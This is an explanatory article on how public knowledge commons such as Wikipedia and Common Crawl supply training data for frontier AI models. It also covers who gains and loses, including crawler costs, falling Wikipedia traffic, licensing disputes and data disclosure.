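# Who benefits when public knowledge commons are used to train frontier AI models

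## What a knowledge commons is and how it enters a model

A knowledge commons is a body of knowledge that anyone may use, together with the people and rules that maintain it. In Wikipedia, the best-known example, volunteers write the articles, the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers, and anyone may copy the text. Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free server that has operated since 1991. Programmers publish source code in open repositories, many of them on GitHub, and answer one another's questions on Stack Overflow, the largest site in the Stack Exchange network. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has collected copies of web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them.

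Companies have used text from all of these to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few of those companies, called frontier labs, train models that are among the most capable today and charge for their use. Much of the text is older than the models, and its contributors mostly wrote it without pay for a public audience. People disagree about who has benefited and whether anyone owes the commons something in return.

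### Commons, reachable text and licences

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, traces the theory of the commons from Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that a shared resource is bound to collapse. On a shared pasture, Hardin argued, each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so everyone overgrazes. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described open access, a pasture with no rules. Real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries, often had a community with defined membership that decided who could take what, watched for cheating and punished it mildly at first.

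Charlotte Hess and Ostrom argued in 2007 that this theory still applies to knowledge. Copying an article doesn't use it up, but the upkeep can run short, because servers get congested and people who check and correct articles give up time they could spend on other things. Yochai Benkler, a legal scholar, explained in 2002 how people do such work without a firm or a market. Peer production, as he named it, succeeds when a job splits into modules, when the modules are small and varied enough for people with different amounts of time, and when combining them takes little effort. For example, a Wikipedia editor can fix a comma or write a whole article, and the software merges either change in seconds.

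*Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana et al., 2025) counts the volunteers, archives and researchers who curate a collection as part of the commons. By that definition, a lab that downloads Wikipedia copies the collection but not the rest of the commons, which still has bills to pay and needs new editors.

A knowledge commons differs from text that is merely reachable online, such as a newspaper's website or a stranger's blog, which anyone can read but whose owner has usually given no permission to reuse it. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between datasets that are openly licensed in all their parts and datasets that are only downloadable, with no claim about the rights in their contents. People often confuse the two because a compiler can put an open licence on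 the arrangement of a dataset without having the power to relicense the texts inside. Common Crawl's archive is a shared resource, but most of the pages in it are merely reachable text.

An open licence is a standing permission to copy and reuse a work, often with conditions. An attribution licence, such as Creative Commons BY, requires the reuser to name the author. A share-alike licence, such as the one covering Wikipedia's text, also requires adapted versions to carry the same terms, which programmers call copyleft. Permissive software licences (MIT, BSD, Apache) require little more than keeping the copyright notice with the code. Works in the public domain have no owner and no conditions, but they are not necessarily easy to obtain. Baack and colleagues cite a New York Public Library estimate that some 480,000 books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the US public domain because their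 copyrights were not renewed, but nobody has yet identified which books they are.

### From page to model

To turn web pages into training data, developers first crawl the web or download a ready-made copy, such as Common Crawl's archive or the files that Wikipedia publishes for bulk reuse. They filter out text they judge to be poor and remove duplicates. Next they give each source a mixture weight, which is the share of training examples to draw from it. They then pretrain the model on this text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program adjusts the model's parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a unit of about three quarters of an English word).

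Filtering removes most of the crawled text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text for GPT-3 and kept 570 gigabytes, choosing pages that resembled a set of high-quality reference texts. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly chosen pages, and discarded those that did not look like references. Wikipedia's editors thus supplied some of the training text, and the references they had chosen over the years set the standard for selecting most of the rest.

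The cleaning also removed names. Touvron and colleagues deleted the bibliography of each arXiv paper and everything before its first section, where the authors are named. They also stripped boilerplate from code files, such as headers, where copyright notices usually appear. They had technical reasons, since a model learns little from repeated boilerplate. But a model trained on such files can learn little from them about who wrote what, and attribution is the one condition that nearly all open licences share.

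### Three published recipes

For a few years developers published what went into their models. The table compares the training data of GPT-3 and the first LLaMA with the Pile, a training set that the volunteer research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) documents that set source by source. Each cell gives the source's share of the training mixture and, in brackets, the number of times training passed over it.

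| Source | GPT-3 (2020) | The Pile (2020) | LLaMA (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 60% (0.44) | 18.11% (1.0) | 67% (1.10), plus 15% (1.06) through C4, a cleaned version |
| Wikipedia | 3% (3.4) | 1.53% (3.0) | 4.5% (2.45) |
| arXiv | no separate entry | 8.96% (2.0) | 2.5% (1.06) |
| GitHub | no separate entry | 7.59% (1.0) | 4.5% (0.64) |
| Stack Exchange | no separate entry | 5.13% (2.0) | 2% (1.03) |
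| These sources together | 63% | 41.3% | 95.5% |

The Pile's percentages are shares of bytes and the other two columns give shares of training examples, so small differences between columns mean little. A missing entry also doesn't show that a source was absent. Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3 could write plausible code even though nobody had gathered a code dataset for it. It presumably learned this from ordinary web pages that contained code. The shares for the smaller commons are therefore better read as minimums.

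Mixture weights can differ a good deal from a source's share of the stored text, and GPT-3 shows how. Its five datasets held 499 billion tokens, of which Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion, or 0.6%. Its mixture weight was 3%, five times as much. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, and the number of passes over a source follows from

passes = mixture weight × tokens read in training ÷ tokens in the source.

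For Common Crawl, that is 0.60 × 300 ÷ 410, or 0.44, so training used less than half of the filtered crawl. The same calculation gives 3.0 for Wikipedia. The paper gives 3.4, a difference of the size expected from rounding in the published inputs. By the paper's figures, training used a passage of Wikipedia nearly eight times as often, on average, as a passage of Common Crawl.

OpenAI's researchers explained that they sampled more often from the datasets they considered better and accepted a little overfitting in exchange. A mixture weight therefore reflects the developers' opinion of a source, not how much worse the model would be without it. Only a comparison of models trained on different data can measure that. Gao and colleagues ran one such comparison with models the size of GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. Models trained on the Pile predicted text from every one of its components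 better than models trained on raw Common Crawl. This is decent evidence that curated sources add something to the raw web, but it doesn't show how much Wikipedia or arXiv contributes individually.

Published recipes were also useful to competitors. *RedPajama* (2024) followed Meta's description of the LLaMA training set source by source, built a close equivalent and released it to everyone.

### What labs disclose now

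In March 2023, OpenAI stopped disclosing how it built its training data. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* mentions publicly available data and data licensed from third parties, but does not describe how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety. Meta had published the mix of data used to train LLaMA only a month earlier, and the other large labs also became less open. Baack and colleagues cite fear of lawsuits as another reason for the secrecy. Outsiders have had to infer what the data contained. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) did this for GPT-3.5 by analyzing its published tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and estimated that 62.6% of the text used to build the tokenizer was code. The model's own training data may have had a different mix.

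Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the Commission asks providers to name the main public datasets and the domains that supplied the most scraped text. It also states that providers need not disclose the exact mix of sources, so a complete summary can still omit how much weight each source had in training.

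OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, the highest of three bands and over twenty times the size of GPT-3's dataset. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl. The template asks for domains, but the summary gives categories, such as technical repositories and "community and general-interest sites". The training data also includes synthetic data, user conversations and material from partners, in unstated amounts. OpenAI adds that it does not seek partnerships solely to obtain publicly available data, which matters to any commons that hopes to be paid for its text.

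Other labs disclose about as much. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by the Dublin research group AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), counts 80 published summaries and 46 models that lack one. It grades GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's models C and D+. The top marks go to small developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, so full disclosure is feasible, at least for developers who build their models around open data. The first filings under California's disclosure law were no more specific, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Nobody outside the labs can therefore fill in the table above for current frontier models.

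### Whether the licence conditions apply

If copyright law already permits a lab to copy a text for training, the lab doesn't need the licence and can ignore it, so the duties to name the author or to share alike may never apply. The same legal terms would then cover training on share-alike text, permissively licensed code and a newspaper article with all rights reserved.

In the United States, the legal question is whether training counts as fair use. This doctrine permits some copying without consent, depending on factors including the copying's purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its use of pirated copies was not. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) summarises the ruling as meaning that there would have been no issue if the company had bought the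 books. Commons text is free to download, so this reasoning favours the labs.

A later ruling by a higher court was less favourable. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used the editorial headnotes of Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that this was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, reads it as a warning to the labs in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to protect the headnotes. Ross's tool returned passages from court opinions and competed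 directly with Westlaw, so the ruling does not settle the case of a general chatbot, though it would weigh most heavily against a model that replaces the site it learned from.

EU copyright law has an explicit exception for text and data mining, but rightsholders can opt out by reserving their rights. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, advised the EU's Court of Justice that training involves copying protected works and that the exception covers it. The opinion does not bind the court. Szpunar also proposed that the judges decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the claimant's articles (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The judgment may therefore not settle how the law applies to training. Whatever the court decides, the opt-out fits a commons poorly, because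 the contributors usually hold the copyright while the host, which runs the servers, controls robots.txt, the file used to ask crawlers to stay away from a website.

Meta's practice in 2023 shows how unsettled the treatment of licensing and copyright in training data was. Touvron and colleagues used only code under permissive licences, but they also used Wikipedia's share-alike text without discussing its licence and included Books3, a collection of books copied from a private file-sharing site.

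### Who stands to gain or lose

Five groups have a stake in this use of the commons. The labs and their investors get training text for little more than the cost of collecting it. Rival developers, including universities and small companies, can download much of the same text but have far less computing power to use it. Users get answers, often for free. Hosts pay for the servers that crawlers use and may lose the visitors they depend on. Contributors gave their time for reasons ranging from generosity to reputation, so a model that repeats their knowledge without naming them may spread it as some hoped but deny others the recognition they wanted.

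The groups overlap. A programmer who spent years answering questions on Stack Overflow may now use a coding model every day, losing as a contributor but gaining as a user. Whether the gain outweighs the loss will vary by person and by commons.

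## How Wikipedia became training data and what it received

Wikipedia went online on 15 January 2001. By its 25th birthday, volunteers had written about 60 million articles in more than 300 languages, according to *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) by Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board. The share-alike licence lets anyone reuse those articles, even in a product for sale, on conditions that don't include payment. Wikipedia benefited mostly from visits to its site, where readers see an edit button and sometimes an appeal for donations, and a few respond.

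### The exchange with Google

For most of Wikipedia's history, those readers came largely from Google. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) describe the exchange in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a white paper for the Swiss branch of the Wikimedia movement. Google's ranking algorithm put Wikipedia near the top of the results and pushed down sites that merely copied it. By 2008, most of Wikipedia's traffic came from Google searches. Google benefited because the articles made its results noticeably better, and it gave the Foundation more than $10 million over the years.

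Nobody had negotiated these arrangements. The money came as gifts, and Google could redesign its results page whenever it liked. In 2012 it began showing facts directly in search results from its Knowledge Graph, a database with many facts from Wikipedia. Someone who only wanted to know the height of a mountain no longer needed to click through to a website, so answers in search results began to replace visits a decade before ChatGPT. In 2018 YouTube, which shares a parent company with Google, started showing Wikipedia text beside videos to counter disinformation.

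Tarkowski and Valdelli say nobody has precisely measured what the exchange was worth to Wikipedia. That makes it hard to measure what Wikipedia has lost since. The benefits were also uneven, because search engines favour pages that are already popular, which sent most of their visitors to the largest language editions.

### From links to answers

According to Tarkowski and Valdelli, AI labs have relied on Wikipedia since at least 2019. The text was free, fairly clean and available in bulk, and OpenAI weighted it heavily in GPT-3's training. A model trained on Wikipedia can explain a battle or a chemical reaction without sending readers to the article it learned from.

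Chatbots and search engines also retrieve text from Wikipedia when a user asks a question. The system searches the web, copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input, and has the model write an answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The most widely seen example is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. They link to a few sources, but readers often have no reason to click through.

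On 29 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation asked the federal court in New York hearing the *New York Times* case against OpenAI for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. According to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026), the Foundation argues that training on copied text is probably fair use and that retrieval probably isn't. If retrieval isn't fair use, a chatbot that copies from Wikipedia to answer a question would have to credit it and keep the material under the same licence. The Foundation also argues that copying a page from a website should not by itself count as a use under copyright law. The newspapers disagree. By early November the judge had not decided whether to accept the brief.

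The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, wants the license conditions to apply when a reader receives an AI model's answer. A credit at that point might also bring the reader to the site. The Foundation does not argue that the share-alike condition binds a model trained on Wikipedia's articles. Individual editors could argue that it does, since they hold the copyright in what they wrote.

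### What the crawlers cost

Bot visits have grown while human visits have fallen. The Foundation discovered how much bots were costing it while migrating its systems, when engineers noticed that little of the most resource-intensive traffic looked like it came from ordinary web browsers. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper published by Wikipedia's volunteers, reprinted the Foundation's findings that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of this traffic. Per page view, bots therefore generated about three and a half times as much of it as people did.

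The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* slides attribute the difference to caching. People mostly read popular pages, and the Foundation keeps ready-made copies of those in a cache, which can answer requests using few resources. Crawlers request everything, including pages that hardly anyone reads. The cache often has no copy of such a page, so the request goes to the main data centre.

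Crawlers also take images and video. The bandwidth that people and bots use to download Wikimedia's files has grown by 50% since January 2024, and Tarkowski and Valdelli attribute most of the growth to automated scraping of Wikimedia Commons, the media library that supplies Wikipedia's pictures. This leaves less capacity for sudden surges in human traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English article drew more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers handled. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. According to the Foundation's account, which The Living Library excerpts, network traffic doubled and some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour.

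Bots generated more than 88 billion page views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Monthly traffic from crawlers that identify themselves peaked at 5.9 billion views in October 2023 and had fallen to 3.5 billion by March 2026. Traffic from automated visitors that do not identify themselves rose from an average of 0.9 billion views a month in 2021, when Wikipedia began tracking them, to a peak of 4.5 billion in September 2025. Hosts find it harder to ask these visitors to slow down because they must detect them first.

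*Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) concludes that people who donate to Wikipedia are unwittingly subsidising proprietary AI. The traffic figures partly support this, but they include search engines' crawlers, which bring readers back to Wikipedia, and they don't separate out the AI labs. They also measure shares of traffic, so a 65% share of the most expensive traffic doesn't mean a 65% share of the Foundation's bill. AI companies have clearly imposed costs on Wikipedia, but the dollar amount is unclear.

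### Fewer readers

Counting human readers has also become harder because some bots pass for people. In May 2025 the Foundation noticed unusually high traffic that appeared to be human, most of it from Brazil, and revised its methods for detecting bots. In October 2025 Marshall Miller, a senior director of product at the Foundation, announced that the revised count showed roughly 8% less human traffic than in the same months of 2024, in a statement that FlowingData quotes. Those months were March to August, according to Cyber Daily's *Wikipedia says AI is hurting traffic* (2025).

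The fall has since steepened. Tarkowski and Valdelli report an average decline of 8% for 2025 and 11.7% for the first five months of 2026. In May 2026 people viewed Wikipedia's pages 12.4 billion times, the lowest monthly figure since the current records began in 2015. Some of the measured decline may come from better bot detection, since any disguised bots counted as people in 2024 would make the fall since then look larger than it was. But the decline has gone on for so long that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

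Miller attributed the decline to generative AI and social media, and singled out search engines that answer questions directly. This was a judgement, not a measurement. Henner calculates that page views fell by 9% while internet use grew by 83% over a period that began in 2016, well before chatbots. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025), which uses estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb, reports that monthly visits to Wikipedia fell by 22.7% between March 2022 and March 2025. AI Overviews existed for only the last ten months of that period. Of the 50 information sites in the comparison, 36 lost traffic, so much of the cause probably lies outside Wikipedia.

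Tarkowski and Valdelli report that a drop in Google referrals accounts for nearly all of the fall in human traffic between 2022 and 2025. Google sent 22% fewer visitors over that period, and the share of human traffic that came from search engines fell from 48% to 36%. A referral may have disappeared because the reader found the answer on Google's own page, asked ChatGPT instead, or watched a video and never searched at all.

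### The effect of AI Overviews

To isolate one of these causes, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares the English, German and French versions of the same Wikipedia articles. Google made AI Overviews a default part of search in the United States in May 2024 but only began to do so in the European Union in early 2025. About 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, while the German and French editions have mostly European readers. If AI Overviews divert readers, visits from search should have fallen more for an English article than for its German or French version.

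Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, of the University of Washington, matched 499,927 English articles with their German counterparts and 530,873 with their French counterparts. They used the Foundation's public monthly counts of visits from external search engines for December 2023 to December 2024. The table shows average monthly search visits per article.

| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
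|---|---|---|---|
| English (matched with German) | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English (matched with French) | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Visits fell everywhere, but they fell more in English. The extra English fall is the estimate of what AI Overviews did:

relative change = (English after ÷ English before) ÷ (German after ÷ German before) − 1.

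Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that search visits to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45% relative to German Wikipedia and by 4.82% relative to French Wikipedia. Their regression allows for each article's usual popularity in each language and for anything that affected both languages in a given month. They estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

Judging by the falls in the German and French editions, about two thirds of the English fall would have happened without AI Overviews. Part of that is probably seasonal, since the later period includes the summer. Part may be due to ChatGPT, which Germans and French people also use. The comparison cancels out any loss that all three editions share, so the study cannot show how much Wikipedia has lost to AI as a whole.

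The result also assumes that visits to the different editions would have moved in parallel if Google had changed nothing. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested this by pretending that the launch had happened in March 2024, and they found no significant effect. They also calculated that the result remains statistically distinguishable from zero if the editions drifted apart for other reasons by up to 40% of the largest pre-launch change for German, and up to 35% for French. This makes the result only moderately robust. With only five months of earlier data, all from winter and spring, they could not check whether English speakers look things up less in summer than Germans do.

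Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe (2025), in *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*, report a Foundation engineer's finding that Google switched Wikipedia to a new crawler at around the same time, apparently in May 2024. Visitors arriving from Google then had to wait for an extra redirect between the mobile and desktop sites, and some may have given up. The problem went unnoticed for over a year. The comparison accounts for this only if the switch affected all the editions about equally.

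The true effect may be larger. The English edition has many readers outside the United States, and Google showed summaries for only some queries, so the average includes many people who never saw one. If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits fell by roughly 13%. The counts also leave out the links that lost visitors would have followed to other articles, and such internal clicks make up about 40% of Wikipedia's traffic. A separate comparison with Japanese articles, which ends before Google brought the feature to Japan in August 2024, gives a fall of 16.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat that figure only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese audience is so different. The figure also suggests that the estimate depends quite heavily on the choice of comparison.

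The evidence that AI Overviews took readers from Wikipedia is fairly good, though the 5% figure is rough and covers only this one feature in its first eight months. A loss of 100 million visits is less than 1% of the page views that all the Wikipedias received in May 2026, so this early effect alone can't explain declines of 8% and 11.7%. But Google had extended the feature to more than 100 countries by early 2025, and nobody has measured its effect since then with the same care.

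Google disputes the study's use of referrals as a metric, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). A year earlier, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, had given a more general defence in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025). She wrote that people were happier with search and using it more than ever, and that Google still sent billions of clicks to the web every day. Google described total clicks on unpaid results as "relatively stable year-over-year" and said their average quality had risen. Social Media Today, which quotes the statement, remarked that Google could be expected to say this.

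Both sides could be right, because a total can stay stable while some sites lose and others gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which comments on Reddit increased after AI Overviews arrived. Google's summaries often link to Reddit, which rarely appears at the top of ordinary search results, so it had more to gain than Wikipedia, which already ranked high. AI summaries cite Wikipedia more than almost any other site, but those links did not make up for the lost visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a two-week field experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users, in which AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on unpaid results. That experiment is harder to reconcile with Google's account, although the participants had volunteered and may not have been typical.

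The evidence on ChatGPT is thinner. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) compared Wikipedia articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with articles that did not. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's summary, the similar articles lost more views after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. This held for popular articles that were fairly new. One would expect this pattern if people were asking ChatGPT instead of reading Wikipedia, but articles that a chatbot can easily imitate may also be the ones that a search panel or a short video can easily replace.

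### Editors and donations

Wikipedia carries no advertising, so a drop in page views matters mainly if it means fewer editors or donors. Lyu and colleagues also studied editing and found weaker evidence of a decline. Earlier research suggests that volunteers contribute more when they have a larger audience, so a fall in readership could reduce editing after a delay. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan raise this possibility but do not test it.

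Netha Hussain, a physician who edits medical articles, told a panel at Wikimania 2026, the Wikimedia movement's annual conference, that AI tools had saved her a lot of time on tedious formatting. She also said that with fewer people coming to the site, she had fewer colleagues to consult about a citation. One editor's experience doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that the number of edits could hold up for a while even as the community shrinks.

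Donations had not fallen with readership by the end of the financial year to June 2025. Oltrepier and colleagues report that the Foundation's revenue that year was the highest in its history. According to *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*, a newsletter from the consulting agency Beutler Ink, the Foundation's tax filing shows revenue up $20 million and assets up $25 million on the year before. Those accounts end before the steepest falls in readership, so they don't show whether fewer readers will eventually mean less money.

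They do make it harder for the Foundation to ask for more. In December 2026 it showed British readers an appeal that mentioned the rising cost of hardware. International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) reports that critics on social media asked why an organisation with $328 million in assets needed their help. Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, raised a longer-term worry at Wikimania. He described a person who used to read three or four articles a month and now reads none, while an AI agent on their computer reads fifty. Wikipedia would then have far more traffic but no reader to ask for a donation.

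### Selling delivery of free text

In 2021 the Foundation set up a business, Wikimedia Enterprise, to charge its heaviest users. The articles are free for anyone to download, so customers pay for delivery. The paid data feeds supply articles in large volumes and in a format that software can easily read, with a level of service that the free channels don't promise.

Google was Wikimedia Enterprise's first customer. Smaller ones followed, including the search engine Ecosia and the open-data developer Pleias, which Enterprise mentions in its review of 2025. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales publicly urged Google, OpenAI and other companies to pay instead of scraping. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were among its paying partners.

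In the year to June 2025, Wikimedia Enterprise took in $8.3 million and spent $4.4 million. Its revenue grew by 148%, from a little over $3 million, and it had repaid the Foundation's initial investment. Enterprise supplied 4% of the Foundation's total revenue. Its revenue came to about 13 cents for each of the roughly 64 million articles Wikipedia then had, or 6 cents after costs. These figures predate the January 2026 announcement, so Enterprise may well earn more now.

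Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculated that the visits Wikipedia lost to AI Overviews would be worth between $10.8 million and $37.1 million a year to a site that sold advertising. Even the lower figure is more than Enterprise earned from all its customers in 2024–25. Wikipedia would never have collected that money, but one feature from one company may have displaced that much commercial value.

Khattar and Kostakis object to the deals for a different reason. They accept that Wikipedia needs money and that heavy commercial users should pay, but they criticize the Foundation for negotiating in private with a handful of very large firms, which could gain influence over Wikipedia by threatening to leave. Enterprise brings in only 4% of the Foundation's revenue, so that danger is still some way off. Another year of growth at the same pace would bring Enterprise to about $20 million, or around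 a tenth of the Foundation's income. Customers don't need the contract, which is the more immediate problem.

At Wikimania, Lane Becker, who negotiates for Enterprise, called Wikipedia's licences "our greatest strength and our greatest weakness", and said that companies dislike paying for something they have already received for free. Wikimedia has very little leverage over price because a customer can instead collect, clean and update the text itself. Enterprise can't charge much more than that would cost, however valuable the text is to the customer's models. OpenAI's stated policy of not seeking partnerships solely to obtain publicly available data follows the same logic.

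The Foundation can make scraping less attractive by blocking abusive scrapers, and its plan for 2026–27 includes stronger protection against them. It can't restrict the free downloads without giving up part of its mission, and Wales told the conference that generative AI was no reason to do that. Becker thinks Wikimedia's real leverage is moral, because people trust it in a way they don't trust the companies it negotiates with. He added that neither the Foundation nor the wider movement had yet worked out how to use that leverage.

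## How Common Crawl came to supply the labs

Everyone who edits Wikipedia agrees to let others reuse the text, but most people whose pages are in Common Crawl's free archive never agreed to anything similar. News publishers have objected forcefully, and blame Common Crawl as well as the labs that train on its files.

### A crawl for companies that weren't Google

Gil Elbaz co-founded an advertising company that Google bought in 2003, and he worked at Google until 2007. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation study, quotes his later account of why he left. Elbaz thought Google's stock of web data gave it an incredible advantage, and he worried that the company could become "a monopoly of innovation". He was explaining why he started Factual, a location data business, but Baack argues that the same idea motivated Common Crawl, which Elbaz founded in 2007.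 Its stated mission was to offer small start-ups and individuals the kind of web crawl that only large search companies had.

Elbaz expected people to build products with Common Crawl. In 2012 he gave the example of someone making a restaurant search app, who could use the crawl for free or pay Factual a small fee for tidier data.

For most of Common Crawl's history, most of its users were researchers. In 2014 Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning used it to train GloVe, a method of representing words as lists of numbers. Common Crawl also lists machine translation, public health and monitoring misinformation among the uses of its data. It did little to clean the archive because some researchers may need pages that others would discard. Someone measuring hate speech needs pages that contain it, and Common Crawl argued in 2011 that someone building a spam filter needs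 spam. This also suited AI developers, who could apply their own filters.

### What the crawler saves

Common Crawl doesn't copy the whole web, or even the whole of any site. It keeps a list of addresses, about 25 billion of them in August 2023, and picks a few billion for each crawl. It chooses mainly by harmonic centrality, which measures how easily someone could reach a domain by following links from other domains:

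harmonic centrality = sum, over all other domains, of 1 ÷ (number of links on the shortest path from that domain).

Common Crawl scores each domain by how many other domains link to it and how directly, and takes more pages from those with higher scores. If ten domains link to a site directly and another twenty are two links away, the site scores 10 + 20 ÷ 2, or 20. Wikipedia therefore appears in every crawl, while a site that few others link to may never appear. Baack warns that this works against communities with little presence online. The archive also leans towards English, which makes up about 43% of the content.

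For each page, the crawler saves the HTML that the site's server sends and usually ignores images. Common Crawl publishes the results as WARC files, which hold the server's responses, and WET files, which hold only the plain text. It cuts off very long pages, and the limit was 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and has been 5 mebibytes since then. The releases have become smaller. Baack puts the monthly crawls between 2017 and 2023 at three to five billion pages, and Common Crawl puts the September 2026 release at 2.17 billion.

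Because Common Crawl's crawler saves the server's response, it also gets articles that publishers meant for subscribers. Many news sites send the full text to every visitor, then use a script in the browser to hide it from anyone without a subscription. The crawler never runs the script, so it keeps the full article. The journalist Alex Reisner explained this in The Atlantic in November 2025 and estimated that the archive held millions of articles from publications such as The Economist and The Wall Street Journal.

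Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*, a blog post that quotes Reisner at length, points out that publishers chose this design partly so that search engines could read their articles. Withholding the text until the reader logged in would probably have reduced their search traffic, so they accepted a paywall that crawlers could read past. This was sensible when the main crawlers doing so belonged to search engines, which sent readers to the publishers' sites.

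### From archive to training text

The raw archive is full of menus, error messages, duplicates and pornography, so developers train on filtered versions, and most use one that somebody else has made. Google researchers built one of the most popular, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from the crawl of April 2019. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, dropped pages containing a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) and removed repeated passages. They also deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Mozilla (2024) criticises this last rule because most of the listed words concern sex, and some are harmless words that LGBTQ communities use about themselves.

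FineWeb, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, combines 96 crawls into about 15 trillion tokens, some thirty times the size of GPT-3's dataset. Its developers extracted the text from the HTML instead of using Common Crawl's plain-text files, and they chose between filters by training small models on the filtered data. Anyone can download FineWeb, so a developer can now skip the crawling and most of the cleaning.

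Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30, or 64%, had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The true share may be higher, because the developers of some well-known models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, had not said what data they used. Using Common Crawl had also become a convention. BigScience, an international project to build an open alternative to the big companies' models, added it partly because leaving it out might have made comparisons with earlier models invalid.

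Much less is known about how labs use Common Crawl today. The Atlantic named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon as companies that had trained on the archive, according to the extract in beSpacific's *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry’s Dirty Work*. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra shows that at least one frontier lab still uses it, but outsiders can't tell whether the archive supplies most of the training text or a small part.

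### What Common Crawl told publishers

Reisner's second and more serious accusation was that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers who had asked it to remove their work. He had checked the archive against Common Crawl's search tool, which returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained New York Times articles. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that he found more than 1,000 other domains with false results for several crawls. Most belonged to publishers whose owners had sent legal requests. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

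Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, replied on the day the article appeared. Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, denies lying and says that the crawler doesn't log in to sites, go behind paywalls or ignore robots.txt. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves that publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its search tools. Skrenta adds that those tools were never meant to confirm a deletion.

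The two accounts mostly agree on the facts but differ on whether Common Crawl misled anyone. Skrenta does not deny that old articles remain in the files, and "behind paywalls" can mean logging in without permission, which the crawler doesn't do. The Atlantic has an interest in the dispute, since it has asked Common Crawl to stop crawling its site. But a publisher that searched for its articles and read "no captures" would reasonably have believed they were no longer in the files, whatever Common Crawl intended.

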